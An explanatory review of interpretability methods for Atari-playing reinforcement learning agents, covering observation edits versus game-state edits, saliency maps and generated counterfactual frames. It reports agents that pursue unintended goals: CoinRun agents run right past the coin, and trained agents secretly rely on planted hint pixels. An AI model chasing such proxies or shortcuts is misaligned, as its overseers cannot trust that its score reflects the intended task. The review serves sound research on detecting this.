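# Observation edits and simulator-state edits for testing what deep reinforcement learning agents track

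## What is the difference between editing what an agent sees and editing the game?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, which returns a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Much of this research uses old video games, especially those for the Atari 2600 console, because a game's score provides a ready-made reward. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) adds that professional developers wrote these games for human players, so they weren't designed to suit an experiment.

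A high score doesn't show how the agent achieved it. To find out, researchers can alter the image before it reaches the agent, or alter the game itself, which then draws the image. They then check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### From the game's variables to the agent's action

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. At any moment the simulator, the program that runs the game, holds the state, which is the full set of numbers that determine the situation. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented disassemblies of 22 Atari games to find where such numbers are stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory. For Pong they labelled six: the agent's paddle, the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the opponent's paddle and the two scores. Their list omits the ball's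 velocity, although the game needs it to move the ball. The Pong simulator in *MotionJEPA* (2026) has eight variables, including the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity.

Even the 128 bytes do not always hold a game's full state. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) pointed out that in games played with the paddle controller, the emulator (the software that imitates the console) stores the paddle's rotation elsewhere. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) had treated the 128 bytes as the complete internal state.

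The simulator's rendering function turns its state into a screen image, and the agent observes this image rather than these numbers directly. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which set the pattern for later agents. Each 210×160 colour frame is shrunk to an 84×84 grey one, and the network has one output for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output estimates the future reward from an action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Other agents output logits, raw scores that a formula turns into a probability for each action. The simulator uses the chosen action to compute the next state, and the agent's reward is the change in the game's score. The rendering function then draws the next screen, and the cycle repeats.

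A single screen usually has too little information to play from. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) note in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. A player needs the direction to know where to put the paddle. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave the network a frame stack, the last four frames together, so that it could infer motion from the differences between them. DQN used only one in every three or four frames, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so at 60 frames a second the stack spans at most about a fifth of a second.

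As another remedy, Hausknecht and Stone fed the network one frame at a time and replaced one of its layers with an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries numbers from each step to the next as a memory. Across nine ordinary Atari games, this agent did roughly as well, on average, as one with a frame stack. The choice of design matters when editing frames because a frame drops out of the stack after four decisions, but a trace of it can stay in a recurrent memory for much longer.

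(Papers in the field often call the stacked frames "the state" as well, which blurs the very line that matters for editing.)

### Where each edit enters

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, drew the system as a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it helps to determine. With the loop back to the game added, it reads:

state → pixels → network → logits → action → next state

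The rendering function, which they label F, is the first arrow.

An observation edit changes the image before it reaches the agent and leaves the game's state unchanged. The researcher becomes a second cause of the pixels, besides the game ("another parent" in the diagram). The altered pixels no longer depend on the state. If someone paints out the ball, for example, the game still has a ball, but its position no longer affects that part of the image. Most saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much the network's output changes when each image region changes, use observation edits.

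In a state edit, the researcher changes one of the simulator's variables, and F then draws the image from the changed state as usual. Let s be the original state, s′ the edited state and M a change to the image. After an observation edit, the agent receives M(F(s)) and the game continues from s, whereas after a state edit, the agent receives F(s′) and the game continues from s′.

Hausknecht and Stone's Flickering Pong edits only the observation. At every step, there is an even chance that the agent sees a blank instead of the screen, but the ball keeps moving either way. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) also separate the game's state from what the agent sees, using their own Pong-like game. Fifteen numbers describe the ball and the bat, and a function draws them as a grey image. When the researchers test their image-based agent, they add noise and blur only to the image.

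State edits require a game whose internal state researchers can read and change. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rewrote three Atari games so that a researcher can pause play, export the state, change it and resume. According to the paper, researchers at the time already intervened on an agent's perception, actions and reward, but seldom on the environment itself. JAXtari, a more recent rewrite of over 45 games, lets researchers edit the state between any two steps.

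### One Pong ball, moved both ways

Suppose the ball is dropping by 2 units per frame and has reached height 60, measured downwards from the top of the screen. A researcher suspects that the agent follows the ball with its paddle, and so puts the ball at height 20 in frame 10. (The numbers are invented, and they count only the frames that reach the network.)

| Frame | Ball painted elsewhere: in the game | Ball painted elsewhere: in the image | Ball moved in the game: in the game | Ball moved in the game: in the image |
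|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | 62 | 62 | 22 | 22 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |

In frame 10 the agent receives the same picture either way, provided that the painting is good enough. The earlier frames are the same too, so the network computes the same scores for the same actions. If the only question is which action the network picks at that instant, the two edits are interchangeable. (Plenty of painted frames are not good enough, in the sense that the game could never draw them, and that is a large difficulty of its own.)

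The two edits have different effects from frame 11. After the observation edit, the painted ball is gone and the real one, which kept moving on its original course, is visible again at 62. The edit can affect the rest of the game only through how the paddle moved in the meantime. If the agent moved up towards the painted ball, it has to come back down, and with bad timing it loses a point. After the state edit, the ball really is at 22, then at 24, and every later frame follows from the new position. The ball bounces off walls on its new course, the opponent has to respond to it, and whoever misses it concedes a point.

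The researcher could in principle keep painting the false ball into later frames. But to paint frame 11, they would have to work out where the false ball would be by then, and a few frames later, whether it would have hit the paddle and at what angle it would bounce off. That amounts to writing a second game of Pong on top of the first, and the score would still depend on the true ball.

The frame stack slightly complicates both edits. The painted frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so the network keeps receiving the false ball after the screen has returned to normal. With the state edit, the three older frames in the stack at frame 10 still show the ball near 60, so the stack contains a jump that no ball in Pong makes. By frame 13 the stack holds only frames from after the edit. A recurrent agent's memory doesn't drop old frames after a fixed number of steps, and Atrey and colleagues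 warn that their own method, which edits the state, would not work well for repeated edits on agents with that kind of memory.

### Why anyone wants to pull features apart

Researchers make these edits because training often leaves an agent's goal ambiguous. If two features always occur together while the agent learns, it cannot learn from reward which one matters.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. At test time they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the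 coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, replicated the result.

The score alone would have been a poor guide to whether the agent was seeking the coin. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

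Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end of the level, but the wall is still at that end. An agent that heads for walls would therefore behave the same way in Langosco and colleagues' first test as one that heads right. So they made a second change to the game and let the agent walk through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. That favours "move right" over "move to the wall", but the test exists only because someone thought of the wall as a rival explanation. An edit separates only the features that the researcher picks, so it can't show which of the features still bundled together the agent tracks.

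Changing the training levels can also reduce the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. But this requires knowing in advance which features to separate, and it is hard to guess what an agent will do if the ambiguity remains. In one of their mazes, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem, which matched the colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on mazes with coloured shapes and found the opposite, that shape usually counted for more than colour. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the results hardly contradict each other, but they suggest that finding out which feature an agent follows requires testing that agent.

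### One action, or a goal over many steps

Asking why an agent pressed right at a particular moment is different from asking whether it is trying to get the coin. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers partly by this distinction, separating explanations of a single action from explanations of a stretch of play and of the agent's policy, its overall rule for choosing actions. Editing a single frame gives direct evidence about a single action. If moving the ball from 20 to 60 in the frame changes the network's choice from "up" to "down", then the ball's position in the image affected that choice.

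An agent that presses right in one frame of CoinRun may want the coin, want the wall, or simply always go right. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a rollout, a stretch of play continued from a chosen state, that is long enough for the agent to reach one thing and pass up another. Brown and Young define preference in these terms. They put each pair of objects into mazes, ran 100 episodes of up to 200 steps, and counted which object the agent reached first. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often, so it is reasonable to call this a preference. If an agent gets stuck or dies after an edit, the edit may have broken its ability to play, in which case the failure isn't evidence about its goal.

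In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, measurements on single frames disagreed with rollouts. Their agents include a critic, a second output that estimates future reward and guides training. On individual frames, the critic gave its highest values when the agent stood at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. From those values, one would expect the agent to stop at the wall or come back to it, but it did neither, which only the rollouts revealed. The mismatch arises partly because the critic doesn't choose the actions, so it doesn't prove that single frames mislead in general.

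An agent tracks a feature, such as the ball, if changing that feature in the game changes the agent's behaviour in the way a claim about tracking predicts. Much of the evidence about what agents track comes from edited images, some of which the game could never produce. How far can an agent's responses to edited images support a claim about tracking, and when does testing the claim require editing the game itself?

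## What do blurring and covering parts of the screen measure?

Researchers build one common kind of saliency map from many small observation edits. They alter one patch of the frame, run the network again, measure how much its output changes, and repeat this for the next patch.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred parts of the screen, an approach that researchers borrowed or criticised in several later methods. Earlier maps of game-playing agents mostly used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Gradients take little compute, but the maps were hard to read, partly because the pixel changes that move the output need not look like anything in a realistic image. Researchers who study image classifiers had also tried covering part of the picture with a grey square. That removes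 information, but it adds new edges and a new colour, and a grey square might make a classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because they wanted to remove information while adding as little as possible.

### One blurred patch, step by step

The agents' network receives each frame as an 80×80 greyscale image. It has a recurrent memory and two kinds of output, the actor's logits and the critic's value estimate.

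To edit frame I around the pixel (i, j), the researchers first make A, a blurred copy of the whole frame (a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels). They then make a mask M, a soft round spot whose values are highest at (i, j) and fall towards 0 with distance, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The edited frame blends the two images:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The agent receives the blurred copy where M is near 1 and the original where M is near 0. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a pixel of the ball has brightness 1.0 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. If the pixel is at the centre of the mask, where M is 1, its brightness drops to 0.2. If it is five pixels from the centre, where M is about 0.61, its brightness drops to 0.39 × 1.0 + 0.61 × 0.2, or about 0.51. The edit smears the ball but doesn't remove it, and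 Greydanus and colleagues interpret this as making the agent less certain where the ball is.

The score for that location is half the squared change in the logits:

S = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

If the logits for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, the differences are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 1.01, and the score is half of that, 0.505. The blur makes the agent much less likely to choose "up", lowering the probability from 63% to 38%.

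The researchers make a separate map for the critic, using half the squared change in its estimate. To save time, they score only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 edited frames for one 80×80 image. They enlarge each grid to screen size and lay it over the game, usually with the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

Because the formula squares the differences, a bright patch shows that the output moved but not which way. The use of logits has a stranger consequence. Suppose that blurring the score display raises all three logits by 1, to 3.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The saliency score is then 1.5, three times the ball's, although the probabilities of the three actions haven't changed at all. (Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.)

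The recurrent memory matters even more for what a map can show, because the researchers blur only the current frame and everything the memory carries comes from clean frames. The score measures how much the output depends on the detail at one spot in this frame, given the rest of the frame and an intact history. If the ball has been on screen for a second, the network may already hold a good estimate of its course, so an agent could follow the ball closely and still get a low score at the ball's location.

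Greydanus and colleagues knew that blurring the screen didn't measure the agent's memory, so they also tried shrinking the numbers in its recurrent layer by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the most effect just before the ball met the paddle. They called the result preliminary because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Other ways to cover, and other ways to score

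Another method slides a solid-colour square across the frame and records how far the chosen action's score falls. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, call this the first and most basic method of its kind.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once. They draw a coarse random grid of ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly so that it has no hard edges, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, which dims some regions to black. After repeating this with N masks, they compute the importance of pixel λ as

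S(λ) = 1 / (N · E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(λ)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the score of one action, and E[M] is the average value of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets S(λ) more simply as the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible, if one ignores the soft edges. A pixel that makes no difference therefore gets the overall average rather than zero, so only the contrast between pixels is informative. Covering random combinations helps when the network can read the same fact from either of two places, because covering one place at a time would make both look unimportant.

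Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, mask whole objects. They find each object by comparing parts of the screen with a stored picture of it, paint over it in the background colour, and subtract the new value of the chosen action from the old one. They keep the sign of the difference, so a pellet counts as "good" for the agent if the value falls when it disappears, and a ghost counts as "bad" if the value rises. People find a map of objects easier to read than a map of pixels, but it can only show objects that the researchers listed.

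Iyer and colleagues tested whether the object maps helped people understand the agent by showing 40 participants clips of Ms. Pac-Man. When asked whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched, participants were right 61% of the time. Those given the maps predicted the agent's next move correctly 58.0% of the time, and those given ordinary screenshots did so 56.5% of the time, which is not a significant difference. In one clip, however, 60% of the map group correctly expected the agent to keep going down towards the pellets, while 75% of the screenshot group expected it to turn left for a cherry.

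In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) kept the edits but scored them differently. They observed that existing maps highlighted features that had little to do with the chosen action. In one position, the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps two black pieces. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so the older formulas mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, and the older formulas can mark that pawn too.

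Their method, SARFA, first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and computes Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share after the edit. It then leaves out the chosen action, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, and measures how much the edit changed them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. This is converted into K = 1/(1 + D), which falls as D grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is high only if both are high.

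Applied to the invented Pong numbers, with the logits now standing in for action values, the formulas disagree about which patch matters:

| Blurred patch | Half the squared change | Signed change in the chosen action | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.505 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Score display | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only SARFA assigns no importance to the score display. This is right for explaining why the agent pressed "up", but SARFA would miss the display's effect on the agent's estimate of how well it will do.

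For Atari games, Puri and colleagues use the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues. In chess, they remove one piece at a time and compare only the moves that are legal both before and after. Removing a piece is closer to a state edit than blurring is, because a chess program receives the position itself, but they don't play on from the altered position. They never remove a king, because the rules don't allow a board without one, so the king gets no score even when the move depends on it. This happens in one of their examples, where a rook sacrifice works because White's bishop then pins a black rook to the black king. They point out that removing the paddle from Pong raises the same difficulty. A method that only removes things also cannot show that an empty square mattered.

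In Puri and colleagues' user study, 40 chess players solved 15 puzzles, some with a map and some without. Accuracy was 72.41% with SARFA's maps, 56.67% with no map, 40.84% with Greydanus and colleagues' maps and 24.60% with Iyer and colleagues' maps. Puri and colleagues describe the last as marginally better than no map, but their own figures contradict this. The study shows that SARFA often marks the pieces a human needs to notice. Huber and colleagues fairly object that this shows agreement with human reasoning, and that a map can look convincing without matching what the agent computes.

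### What researchers read from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds when they saw from the maps that, as the ball approached, the bright region covered the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting Pong's determinism by carrying out a precise series of learned actions, with little need to watch the ball.

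That could be true, but the maps fit other explanations equally well. The agent's memory held clean frames of the ball, and the blur left a faint trace of it in the current frame. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and a Pong network may be able to do something similar. After the winning shot, the bright region moved to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues found this natural because neither paddle could affect the outcome any more. But none of the agent's actions could affect it either, so a high score at that point can't mean that the agent needed the ball to decide something useful.

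In Space Invaders they had been unsure whether the agent was spraying shots at dense groups of aliens or picking out individuals. In the saliency videos, the actor's map lit up on one alien, the agent fired, and the critic's map then lit up on the same alien before the reward arrived. They read this as aiming. The order of events makes it better evidence than a single still would be, although it comes from a qualitative look at a few episodes. (They also read a tunnelling strategy into the Breakout maps, a claim that Atrey and colleagues later tested by changing the game.)

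The maps were most useful when they led researchers to something they could check without the maps. For several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, the maps highlighted corridors but not ghosts. This prompted the researchers to look at the reward, which turned out to include no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### The hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer beforehand. They trained new agents to imitate a strong expert agent, and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the expert's most probable action, so the new agents could do well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not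 tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

The maps clearly separated the cheating agents from the others in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), because the cheating agents' saliency was on the hint pixels. The method exposed a serious flaw that neither the score nor the behaviour had revealed.

It also worked for people who weren't experts. In a survey, 31 students watched a cheating agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they answered:

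| | Can't tell | Cheating agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

Respondents were asked what the cheating agent mainly used to make its decisions. With only the video, 67.7% named the ball, and with the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels.

Hint pixels suit the method unusually well. The hint for a frame's action appears only in that frame, so the agent can't use its memory of earlier frames instead, and the hint sits in a known place where a blur damages it, whereas neither is true of a ball in flight. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had planted the feature themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bright patch can expose a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that a dark patch means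 the agent ignores what is there.

### When the blur looks like a target

A blur meant only to remove information can also add some. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) found this in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, after training simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to reach for a red ball using a camera image. Some agents confused the blurred spot with the target. The map then lights up wherever the researcher puts the blur, because of the edit rather than anything in the scene. Dai and colleagues considered this a failing of the method, not necessarily of the agent.

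Instead of blurring each location, they averaged the frames from many test runs and pasted in a disc from that average, with a radius of five pixels. The disc roughly represents what the network usually sees there, so the edit comes closer to showing what would happen if the object weren't there. The new maps had fewer artefacts.

Even the improved maps did not match the agents' behaviour when Dai and colleagues changed the simulated scene itself. They put a red cube next to the red ball and measured how often the arm still reached the ball. Two kinds of Jaco agent had trained without random variation in colours and textures. One used only the camera, and the other also received readings from its own joints. The map for the camera-only agent showed a lot of saliency on the cube and the other map showed very little, which suggested that the cube would affect the camera-only agent much more.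 But the success rate fell from 99.5% to 27.4% for the camera-only agent and from 99.5% to 25.8% for the agent with joint readings.

### A benchmark of five methods

Huber and colleagues compared five methods on DQN agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout: a solid patch, the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE, SARFA and LIME. LIME divides the image into segments, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results. To keep poor tuning from skewing the comparison, the researchers first tried thousands of settings and kept the best that could produce a map within three seconds.

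One test checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it as well, and so on, and compared the new maps with the original. A map that stays the same after its network has been scrambled can't accurately show what the network computes. Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was scrambled, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Huber and colleagues then tested parts of the method separately. Replacing the blur with black circles barely helped, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all of them made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the scoring formula and means that the blur did not cause this weakness.

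The other test checks whether a map's highest-ranked pixels influence the agent. It starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, highest-ranked first. If the map is good, the agent's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The researchers ran the test on 1,000 frames from each game, covering them once with black and once with random noise.

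They also measured the value of the agent's situation separately from the "advantage" of each action, which is how much the action's value exceeds the situation's. A DQN's output combines the two, so a high value for "left" may mean that left is the right move or that the agent is doing well whatever it does.

No method did well throughout. Solid patches did best at finding what matters to the value of the situation, and SARFA at finding what matters to the choice of action, but each depended heavily on the filler. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

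| How the map was made | Output measured | Tested with black | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch, black | Value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Solid patch, grey | Value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA, black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The map made with a black patch scores by far the best in one column and worse than a random map in the other, and using a grey patch reverses the result. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch roughly deletes an object, whereas a grey patch on a black background adds one. The spread between frames is about as large as some of these averages, and the ranking was different in Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures. RISE came closest to working with both coverings, but did considerably worse than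 a method whose filler matched the test.

Huber and colleagues conclude that a map shows how sensitive the agent is to a specific type of perturbation. This also applies to the blur, although its inventors chose it partly to avoid the dependence on colour. The benchmark has the same limitation, because it has to cover the frame with something to grade the maps.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly use saliency maps, often as illustrations alongside other results. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) includes maps for robot arms in an appendix as qualitative support for its measurements. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three driving agents and reports that the one with the steadiest maps also drove furthest, in simulation and on a physical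 track. That agreement is reassuring, but three agents are too few to establish that the features in the maps explain the driving. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the maps during training, masking the pixels with small gradients so that the network concentrates on the rest.

Work that treats saliency maps as measurements has become more careful. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames and follow the totals through training. Since the frames don't change, any shift in the totals must come from a change in the network. They repeat their main results with gradient and perturbation methods, because different methods can produce different maps of the same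 network. They also test behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout, because they can't tell from the totals alone whether the agent uses a feature.

Another approach edits the observation and measures the effect on the whole task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. It replaces blocks of the input, runs the controller again from the same starting state, and records whether the robot still completes the task. Removing the blocks that this method ranked highest lowered the success rate more than removing those ranked highest by the immediate change in action, with scores of 0.810 and 0.670 (a random ranking scored 0.278). The comparison favors methods that rank blocks using whole runs, because it also scores them on whole runs, and a simpler method that leaves out one block at a time came close, at 0.780. Still,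 the gap between 0.810 and 0.670 suggests that the inputs that most change the next action aren't always the ones the robot needs to finish the task.

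## How do generative models draw counterfactual frames?

A counterfactual frame is a real frame with the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action. It is meant to show what the frame would have to contain for the agent to act differently, which a saliency map doesn't show.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man. The agent doesn't take the fastest path to a pill, either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it hasn't recognised the path. In the altered frame, without the ghost, the agent takes the path, so it was probably avoiding the ghost.

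When the agent chooses action a on frame s, the researcher wants a frame s′, as close to s as possible, on which the agent chooses a different action a′. The papers call s′ a "counterfactual state", but producing it is an observation edit. s′ is only an image without corresponding simulator variables, so researchers cannot continue the game from it.

A generative model is a network that learns from many example frames to draw new ones. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, had one redraw the entire Atari frame because filling in regions, as researchers do with photographs, easily breaks the rules of the game. Adjusting the pixels directly until the action changes also works poorly. Changes too faint to see can flip a network's choice, and such a frame (an adversarial example) explains nothing. In a later version of the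 same work, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried an existing pixel-based method on Atari frames, and it returned either the original picture or one covered in "snow".

### Separating the scene from the action

Olson and colleagues split a trained agent's network into two parts. The first part, A, turns a stack of four frames into 256 numbers, z, which are the agent's internal features. The last layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action. Without changing the agent, they let it play for 25 million steps with some random actions mixed in, and train four more components on the resulting data.

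The first two networks are an encoder, E, which compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and a generator, G, which draws a colour frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The researchers train them together to reproduce the original frame. Ideally, someone could keep the 16 numbers, shift probability from "left" to "right", and get a similar scene in which the agent would go right.

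With only this training, however, the generator doesn't use the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers already contain enough information to redraw the frame. The third component, a discriminator, prevents this. It learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible (formally, to maximise its entropy). The encoder therefore learns to leave out information that would reveal the action, so the generator has to get it from the probabilities. The idea comes from an earlier system that encoded a picture of a flower without its colour, so that it could redraw the flower in another colour.

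A setting called λ determines how strongly the encoder is trained to hide the action. A low λ leaves the altered frame almost identical to the original, and a high λ distorts it. The researchers used 50 for most agents and 100 for one agent whose frames otherwise changed too little to see. The size of the "smallest change" therefore depends partly on a λ that people choose by looking at the frames.

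The encoder also removes anything that predicts the action, whether or not the agent uses it. In one frame from Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a building, the altered climber's legs are in position to move up. The picture alone doesn't show whether the position of the legs makes the agent climb or is just how the climber looks when the agent is about to climb.

A generator may leave out small objects, because the errors on thousands of easy background pixels can together outweigh the error on one bullet. Olson and colleagues ignore any pixel within 2 brightness levels (out of 255) of the correct value, so the bullet makes up more of the training error.

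### Searching for a nearby point

To generate a frame on which the agent goes right, the researcher needs to give the generator suitable action probabilities. Setting "right" to 100% produces poor pictures, because the agent's real outputs are seldom that extreme. Olson and colleagues instead search the agent's feature space for a nearby point at which the agent would prefer to go right.

Many combinations of feature values never occur in play, and a search that enters one of these gaps produces an unrealistic frame. The fourth component, a Wasserstein autoencoder, reduces this risk. Its encoder, E_w, compresses the 256 features into a code of 128 numbers, z_w, and its decoder, D_w, reconstructs the features from that code. Training arranges the codes so that they have fewer gaps and similar situations stay close together. The autoencoder loses little that matters for play, since the agent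 got the same average score when it acted on the reconstructed features.

The search starts at the code for the original frames and uses gradient descent to minimise

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term is the squared distance from the starting point, and the second falls as the desired action a′ becomes more probable. Suppose, for example, that "right" is the desired action and has a probability of 0.1 at the starting point and 0.9 at another point. The second term falls from about −0.11 to −2.30, so the search chooses the other point over the starting point if its squared distance is less than about 2.2. The researchers decode the best point into new action probabilities, and the generator draws the counterfactual frame from these and the original 16 numbers.

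"Smallest" thus refers to distance in a recoded version of the agent's features, and a small step there can move several things on the screen. The formula also favors a high probability for a′ but doesn't require a′ to be the agent's first choice. The procedure never runs the agent on the finished frame to see what it does.

### Realism ratings and a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues ran two user studies with people who weren't machine-learning experts. In the first, 30 participants played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images came from the game, ten from the full method and ten from an ablated version that had no encoder, discriminator or Wasserstein autoencoder and generated frames directly from the agent's features. The average ratings were 4.97 for the real frames, 4.00 for the full method and 1.93 for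 the ablated version.

The extra components clearly improve the pictures. The gap between the full method and the real game was almost a whole point. It was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they are equal. Participants were judging whether a picture looked like Space Invaders, and after five minutes of play they could easily miss an arrangement that looks right but never occurs in the game.

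The second study tested whether the frames are useful. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents, a normal one and one that could not see its own ship because they had masked that part of the screen. They had first tried hiding other things, but people could spot those flaws from the agents' behaviour. An agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. The flaw was harder to spot when they hid the ship, and that agent got nearly the same average score as the normal one.

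Sixty new participants watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then looked at ten explanations for each agent, each with an original frame, a second frame on which the agent was supposed to act differently, and a picture highlighting the differences. For half the participants, the generative model drew the second frame. For the other half, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent had taken a different action, and picked the one closest to the original in the agent's features. Participants then saw a chart of their own notes on what each agent seemed to attend to, and said again which agent they thought was malfunctioning.

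| Changed frames | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong after | Can't tell after | Named the exact flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 7% | 3% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 30% | 23% | 17% |

This is the best argument for using imperfect frames, because a small change with some blurring can evidently teach people more than a large change in a real frame. The real frames were faithful to the game, but they were often too different from the original to be informative. Some had many more or fewer aliens, and some came from just after the game had restarted. The flawed agent's ship was often in a different position in the nearest real frame, which hid the flaw. In the generated frames for that agent, the ship never moved, so a participant who noticed this could identify the flaw.

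The fall from 63% to 47% could be chance (p = 0.14), so the stronger finding is how well the group with generated frames did. The study compared generated frames that were close but imperfect with real frames that were distant. No group saw frames that were both real and close, which moving one object in the game itself can produce. The agent's flaw was that it could not see one object at all, and a person can detect that without understanding how the agent uses any of the others.

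### Two submarines, and three missing frames

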